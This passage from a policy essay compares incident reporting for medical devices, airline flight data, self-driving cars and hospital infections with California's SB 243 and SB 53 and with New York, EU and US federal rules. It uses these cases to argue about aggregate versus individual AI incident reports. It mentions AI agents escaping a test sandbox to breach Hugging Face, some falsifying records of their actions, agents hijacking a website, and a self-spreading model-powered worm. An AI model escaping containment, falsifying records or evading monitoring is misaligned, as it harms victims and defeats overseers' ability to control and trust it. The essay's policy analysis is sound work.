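A separate exemption made the public figures misleading. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One such report covered 1,175 alleged injuries, but anyone adding up the public reports would have counted it as one. The FDA had the details, but a member of the public who asked for them could wait up to two years.

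### One description and a count

The FDA still allowed summary reports for some events. In a pilot it announced in 2015, manufacturers filed one report for each combination of model and problem, with a written description and the number of events it covered. According to the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2017), this reduced the number of reports by more than 87% while keeping the essential context.

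The description matters because codes alone can be ambiguous. The FDA gives the example of a report coded for both corrosion and an electrical problem. The corrosion may have caused the electrical fault, the fault may have caused the corrosion, or the connection may be unclear. Similarly, the codes "hidden instruction" and "data leak" on an AI report would not show whether the instruction caused the leak.

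FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2018) made the new format available for many devices, with quarterly reports that the public can read. It also set limits:

- Deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports.
- So do malfunctions that require urgent action to prevent serious harm. After reporting one, the manufacturer must report every similar malfunction individually until the FDA is satisfied with the remedy.
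- New categories of device are generally ineligible for two years, because the FDA wants prompt, detailed information about them.

The best practical argument for summaries is that reviewers no longer have to read thousands of nearly identical reports about a familiar fault, so they have more time for deaths and new dangers. But the pilot's participants were volunteers, and the 87% reduction measures paperwork. The FDA's listed findings concern volume, context and ease of use, not whether manufacturers disclosed malfunctions they would otherwise have left out.

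Individual reports have serious problems too. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within 30 days.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release about the study, says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure appears to include about 685,000 reports with missing or invalid dates, which may or may not have been late. Among reports with usable dates, about 600,000 were late (14% of all reports), and 1,004 of those late reports concerned deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so auditing a few companies could have uncovered much of the late reporting. The study could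 not count events that manufacturers never reported.

Device makers partly depend on hospitals to tell them about failures. Hoyer reports that FDA inspectors visited 17 hospitals in 2015 and 2016 and found that more than half had failed to report deaths of patients with medical devices. An AI company depends less on others to learn of its failures, but often no outside organization keeps a second set of records to compare with the company's.

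### Airlines: summaries in exchange for protection

Airliners record their speed, height, rate of descent and much else during every flight. In a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, an airline analyses the recordings from ordinary flights to find risky habits before they cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to see the trends in this data. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) reports that airlines and pilots' associations supported the idea, but said they would not continue unless the FAA wrote protection from enforcement into its rules.

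The rule took effect in November 2001. An airline with an approved programme gives the FAA aggregate data, such as the average maximum rate of descent on approach for each aircraft type at each airport. In return, the FAA will not use the data to take action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The airline must also tell the FAA about every correction it makes because of the data. If it doesn't fix a problem the data reveal, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and the airline loses protection for data it collects afterwards. Older data stay protected, so the airline has no reason to regret sharing them.

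In the model's terms, the FAA reduced the disincentive to disclose by accepting summaries and promising not to punish. It could do little about the chance of detection, because participation was voluntary and only the airline had the recordings of individual flights.

Airlines did share their flight data, which the FAA combines with other safety information in a national system called ASIAS. By September 2020 the system included data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said represented 99% of air carrier operations, according to HSToday. This is much stronger evidence than the device programme offers that companies will volunteer unflattering information on the right terms. It doesn't show how much summarising the data encouraged airlines to take part, because they got summaries and legal protection together, and they had insisted on the protection.

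The system also helped the FAA adopt 16 major safety initiatives, agency official H. Clayton Foushee wrote, according to The Washington Times (2013). Foushee defended the system's secrecy as necessary to get airlines to hand over information.

FAA guidance advises airlines to remove anything that could identify them before flight data leave their premises, which limits what the FAA can do with the data. If airlines across the industry were approaching one airport too steeply, the FAA would see the trend and could redesign the approach. But if a single small airline had trained its pilots badly, the FAA might see a slight rise in an average and not know which airline to visit. Passengers learn even less, because the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps the information the agency receives confidential.

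Even the national trends did not reach airline inspectors. In 2013, Foushee wrote that the FAA would improve how it shared the system's findings with inspectors over the next two years. In March 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG (2021), the department's internal watchdog, found that inspectors still had no access to national trend information.

A later accident showed that data achieve little when nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Available data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there, but the FAA did not analyse the risk sufficiently or act in time, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The FAA also did not follow recommendations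 from local air traffic control staff. It is therefore unclear whether individual reports would have prevented the FAA's failure.

Airlines have three advantages that AI companies lack. They can measure a plane's rate of descent with an instrument, whereas AI companies have to use a classifier to estimate whether a conversation is fraudulent. Airlines also have a stronger incentive to act on warnings, because they may lose an aircraft if they ignore one, while the victims of a fraud ring are often strangers to the company whose chatbot wrote the messages. Finally, a pool of 41 airlines gives each one some anonymity. If only four or five large AI companies submitted unnamed totals, a reader could probably identify the largest from the size of its numbers.

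### Self-driving cars: who decides what counts

California went further than the FAA by publishing each company's figures by name. Under rules that took effect in 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles each year how many miles they had driven and how often the system had disengaged. A disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that the human driver had needed to take over for safety. Journalists used the results to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

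The companies had to decide for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google listed 341 disengagements in its first report, which ran to November 2015. It explained that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons the rule did not cover, and that it used simulations to help decide which takeovers to include. Google's reading of the rule was reasonable, but a more cautious company could honestly have reported several times as many disengagements from the same driving.

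A company could also improve its position in the table by testing on quiet roads or moving its hardest tests to another state. Worse, a safety driver might avoid a disengagement by waiting a moment longer to take over. Readers can't tell from the published counts whether any company did these things to look better. The counts are published with the miles driven, so readers can calculate a rate, which they can't do with the FDA's device reports.

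A report on a single event can mislead too. In October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The driverless car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The omission was discovered because there was video of the accident. Investigators could not have checked an annual total of disengagements against that video.

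### Hospital infections: counts that affect payment

US hospitals have a direct financial reason to report low numbers. They submit counts of certain infections to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), using shared definitions and denominators such as the number of days patients had a catheter. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, uses these counts in a score for hospital-acquired complications. Since October 2014, it has cut payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores.

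A hospital can improve its infection score by preventing infections or by finding fewer of them. In 2015, the CDC and Medicare's administrators warned hospitals not to distort the counts by testing patients without symptoms on arrival so that later infections would seem to have begun elsewhere, by avoiding tests on patients who did have symptoms, or by letting managers or doctors overrule the staff who applied the official definitions. An AI company could distort its incident counts in similar ways by making its classifier less sensitive or letting executives reclassify awkward cases.

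Medicare checks some hospitals' figures against patients' medical records. In 2017, the health department's inspector general reported that almost 99% of the hospitals Medicare reviewed for the 2016 payment year had passed, and that Medicare had penalised the few that failed. But Medicare had not chosen any hospital for review because its data looked suspicious, so the high pass rate is weak evidence that gaming was rare. Reviewers also can't find a positive test in the records if nobody ordered the test.

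Linking payment to infections may not have prevented many either. In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for treating certain infections that patients caught there. In a 2012 New England Journal of Medicine study of 398 hospitals and hospital systems, Grace Lee and colleagues reported that the change had no measurable effect on infection rates, which were already falling. This policy came before the 1% penalty and affected payment for individual patients, so the study can't show whether the penalty works.

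Hospitals still have a firmer basis for their counts than AI companies do, because a laboratory test can confirm that a patient has bacteria in the blood.

### What auditors of AI counts would need

An auditor can check a count only if the records behind it still exist. The FDA kept this safeguard when it moved to summaries, because manufacturers must still investigate complaints and keep files on reportable events. An AI company that deleted flagged conversations as soon as it had counted them would leave nothing to audit. Keeping them for a year would solve that problem but would give users somewhat less privacy.

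An auditor who reread a sample of the flagged conversations could tell whether the company had dismissed genuine cases, but would learn nothing about cases that were never flagged.

An auditor could test how many incidents a company misses by opening ordinary accounts, holding 200 scripted fraud conversations with its chatbot over a month, and then asking the company for its records of those accounts. If the company claimed to catch 90% of such conversations and had flagged 180, its claim would look sound, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If it had flagged only 60, its published counts would be far too low. The auditor would not need to read any real user's messages. But the test would work only if the scripts resembled what criminals write and the company could not recognise the test accounts.

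Audits of this kind raise the chance of detection without increasing the harm an honest company suffers by disclosing incidents. Protection from punishment reduces that harm, and it needs exceptions like the FAA's. A regulator could promise not to fine an AI company over incidents that it counted honestly, while keeping the power to act against deliberate wrongdoing, false figures and known faults that the company did not fix.

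The promise would be worth less to an AI company than to an airline if others could still use the figures against it. KFF Health News reported that a retired doctor named Bonner decided to go ahead with a lawsuit against a manufacturer after the FDA's stapler records became public. Such lawsuits may lead to safer products, but they also give other companies a reason to keep their reported numbers low.

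## What AI laws require: counts, individual reports or both

No AI law copies DMARC, but California has passed one law that relies on counts and another that relies on individual reports. Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers developers of the most powerful models. Under these laws, and under European and US federal rules, the regulator and the public can receive very different things:

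| Rule | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 243 | A yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of safeguards | Data from the same report |
| SB 53 | An individual report of each critical safety incident | An anonymised yearly summary |
| EU AI Act | An individual report of each serious incident | No routine publication |
| US securities rules | A filing on each cyber incident that matters to investors | The same filing |

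### SB 243: a count of referrals

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. From 1 July 2027, it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

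- the number of referral notices it issued in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts among users;
- its protocols for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with them.

The report may contain nothing else, and no personal information. The office then posts data from it online. This is very close to aggregate-only reporting, since nobody outside the company receives an account of any individual conversation.

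The March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill 243* (2025) would have made operators report different numbers: how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. It would also have required regular third-party audits. The final law dropped both counts and the audits.

Two hypothetical operators illustrate what the change does. Each operator's users express suicidal thoughts a total of 2,000 times in a year. Operator A detects most of these messages. Operator B has a weak detector and a chatbot that often raises suicide unprompted.

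| | Operator A | Operator B | Which version asks for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages expressing suicidal thoughts | 2,000 | 2,000 | Neither |
| Messages detected | 1,800 | 400 | March 2025 draft |
| Referral notices issued | 1,700 | 400 | Final law |
| Times the chatbot raised the subject | 10 | 300 | March 2025 draft |

Under the final law, A reports 1,700 and B reports 400. A reader might conclude that A's users are in more trouble, or that A looks after them better. The draft required a count of the chatbot's own failures, so it would have exposed B's chatbot if B counted honestly. Neither version would have revealed that A detected 100 messages without issuing a referral, because that takes both the number of detections and the number of referrals.

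One advantage of counting referrals is that operators have little reason to hide a high total, since the law requires referrals and making them is not an admission of wrongdoing. Operators may even have a reason to inflate the total. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the safest course for an operator is to show the hotline number to every user who mentions so much as a bad day. The total would then rise even if no more people were at risk.

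The law doesn't require operators to report the number of users or conversations. Its ban on extra information also prevents them from adding those figures to the report, though they could publish them elsewhere. Without those figures, readers can't calculate a rate. The report counts notices, so one person who returns every night could account for hundreds. The reporting section doesn't specify whether to include notices shown to users outside California, so two companies' totals might not be comparable.

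Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the report has no place for the measurement.

The first reports will cover 2026, so a fault that appeared that January may not show up in public data until 18 months later. That is far too slow for a warning, though it might be fast enough for tracking long-term trends. The privacy risk is very low, though, because a year's total for a large platform reveals almost nothing about any one user. A chatbot with a few dozen users might be an exception, because the law sets no minimum count for publication.

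### Bills to change the rules in 2026

A 2026 bill, AB 1988, would have produced more informative figures. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the 14 April version, which would require operators to detect "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that in context indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The first such expression would trigger a warning. A second within 72 hours would suspend the conversation until a human moderator had reviewed it.

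The bill would have required operators to record every crisis expression they detected, the length of every pause and any action they took, and to report this yearly from 2028. Readers could have compared the numbers of detections and responses. The board's staff noted that the bill set no time limit for the moderator's review, but the length of the pauses would at least have shown which operators were slow. Operators still wouldn't have had to count the messages they missed, or the times their chatbots made a crisis worse.

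GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), an undated status page, shows that the bill had passed the Assembly and was waiting for a Senate committee. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so the bill has lapsed unless the Senate acted on it before then.

Another bill, SB 1119 on children's safety, got further. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it on 31 August and sent it back to the Senate, so its outcome is still open. The bill's title lists a change to the section on referrals but not to the section on reporting. If it became law, operators would probably file the same kind of report, but the total would change if the bill changed when they must refer a user.

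### SB 53: individual reports for the state

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones, must report each "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
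- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply in a test designed to elicit such deception.

A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

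The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports.

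The largest developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They normally do this every three months, according to the office's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The public gets much less information, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Each year, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

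Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident details before they are aggregated, so if the yearly report showed a rise in one category, the office could go back to the cases behind it. The Office of Suicide Prevention could not do this under SB 243, because the data is aggregated before it reaches that office.

One provision could make the yearly totals hard to compare. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, even if it doesn't require reports to California. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard could then stop reporting to the state. The yearly report would then show fewer incidents only because some had been reported to the federal government instead.

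### Why officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The attack killed or injured nobody, and no public estimate put the damage near $1 billion. A July 2025 draft set a higher threshold for deaths, at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

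A second explanation is that the agents were taking part in a test. The law excludes tests only in its clause on deception, and only those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is wrong to state that the law expressly excludes that kind of safety evaluation. Some agents also falsified records of what they had done. One could reasonably argue that this met the fourth definition, if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state evidently disagreed. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

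Mission Local adds that SB 53 also didn't cover incidents disclosed later, including some at Anthropic and Meta and one in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. The first yearly report could therefore show few or no incidents for a year in which the public learned of many. That count would be correct under the law's definition, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it for the total number of AI incidents.

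It also wouldn't show whether companies were obeying the law, because the state would see a zero whether nothing serious had happened or companies had failed to report incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

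### What anonymity removes

If the yearly report listed three loss-of-control incidents, readers couldn't tell whether three developers had one each or one developer had all three. CalMatters points out that the public won't know which models were involved. A hospital choosing between two models would learn that the industry had problems, but not which supplier to ask about them.

Anonymity mainly protects companies whose incidents are not publicly known, because readers would recognise a famous incident from its description. The public has the most to learn from the incidents it doesn't already know about.

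Some accountability remains, because the attorney general and the office can pass individual reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. Failing to report can also bring a fine of up to $1 million. But with a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $200,000. That is 0.04% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the law treats a developer as large. Bad publicity would probably worry such a company more, but anonymity removes most of it.

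The state could make up for this with close supervision. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. Bommasani's group had found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's original bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, would have covered far more incidents. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a safety incident by "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so an event can qualify without anyone being hurt. Qualifying events include a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face breach would very likely have met that definition.

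Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it in 2026, largely to match California's language. The rewritten law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Companies will have to report faster than under California's SB 53, but if the law copies SB 53's definition of an incident, they will have less to report than under the original bill.

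Illinois has passed a similar law that adds a yearly independent audit. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, objects that all three states require incident reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more sympathetic, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

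The European Union's rules are broader than California's. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar threshold. A voluntary code of practice gives developers two to 15 days to report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

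OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. In California officials' view, their state's law did not require a report. GovAI adds, however, that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### Federal rules in the autumn of 2026

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list the older rules that may apply:

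- A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The filing covers the nature, scope, timing and likely effect of the incident.
- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its products are, for example by hiding known weaknesses.

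Unlike either Californian law, the securities rule gives the public a named company and an account of a single event. But it applies only if investors could lose something. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

Members of Congress have introduced bills to close this gap, including one that would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight, but none had become law by early December 2026. The administration has preferred voluntary measures. Duball wrote on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. The federal definition of a "control incident", published that month,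 is also voluntary.

Investigators have also used other powers. Duball reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and risks, a day after reports of a widening FTC inquiry into several developers. A subpoena can obtain far more than the short statement SB 53 requires, but officials have to know that something happened before they can ask about it.

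### The case for more detailed reports

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes that the American states and the EU require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. These two changes would remove both explanations for leaving out the Hugging Face breach. They might also have produced a report in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw models reaching the open internet.

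Other recommendations cover what happens after a report. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they had done it. Counts alone are not enough for any of this, because investigators and regulators need to know which event to investigate and which fault to follow up.

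*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, starts from the purpose of SB 53, which is to let developers design their own safeguards in return for evidence that the government can check. The report recommends that California make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A yearly total would be a poor basis for checking because it gives officials only the company's conclusion. The advice may carry some weight, because one of its writers now works at the office that receives the incident reports.

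More reports would also mean more work. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. If near misses became reportable, a developer running tens of thousands of agents might file hundreds of nearly identical accounts of blocked connections. Counts would work well for these, provided officials could ask for the records behind any count.

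*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, endorsed part of this programme on 18 November. It recommends wider incident reporting, continuing independent oversight and a power to order dangerous models shut down. SB 53's threshold remains the same unless legislators change it.

### Privacy, trade secrets and fear of lawsuits

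The privacy objection to detailed reports is strong for companion chatbots. An individual report under SB 243 could describe a user's suicidal crisis, and removing the name might not hide who they were. The objection is much weaker for an agent that escapes from a test, because most of the evidence is the developer's own logs and no customer was involved.

Rules on preserving data are harder to judge. Requiring developers to keep every conversation for possible investigations would create an enormous store of private material that thieves could steal and litigants could demand. Lawmakers could avoid much of this risk by requiring developers to keep all logs from tests and internal use, but users' conversations only after a flag or complaint.

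Companies also argue that reports would expose trade secrets. CalMatters notes that they commonly make this argument to avoid sharing information about their models. A full account of a breach may describe how a company trains its models, or a security flaw that it hasn't yet fixed. That is a good reason to keep some details from the public for a while, but not from a regulator that must already protect them. The company's name isn't a trade secret, so this argument can't justify hiding it.

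A better argument for anonymity is that companies will report more candidly if a report can't hurt them. This argument persuaded airlines, but their programme was voluntary, whereas SB 53 is compulsory. GovAI proposes trying safe harbours, which protect a company that reports early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests shielding developers from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

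Whether a victim could still sue would depend on the wording of a safe harbour. If it only prevented people from using the report as evidence, Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in using its own server logs. If it protected the company from all liability for the incident in return for reporting it, Hugging Face would have to bear its own losses.

Even a generous safe harbour would not produce reports of incidents that no frontier developer sees. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require these developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models, and it places no duty on companies that build products from freely downloadable models. Matias and Zhang describe an experiment from June 2026 in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm that copies itself from one device to the next and changes its strategy as it spreads. The victims of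 a real worm would probably be the first to notice it. They could write to California's portal, but the form is for incidents involving frontier models, and they might have no way of knowing which model the worm used.
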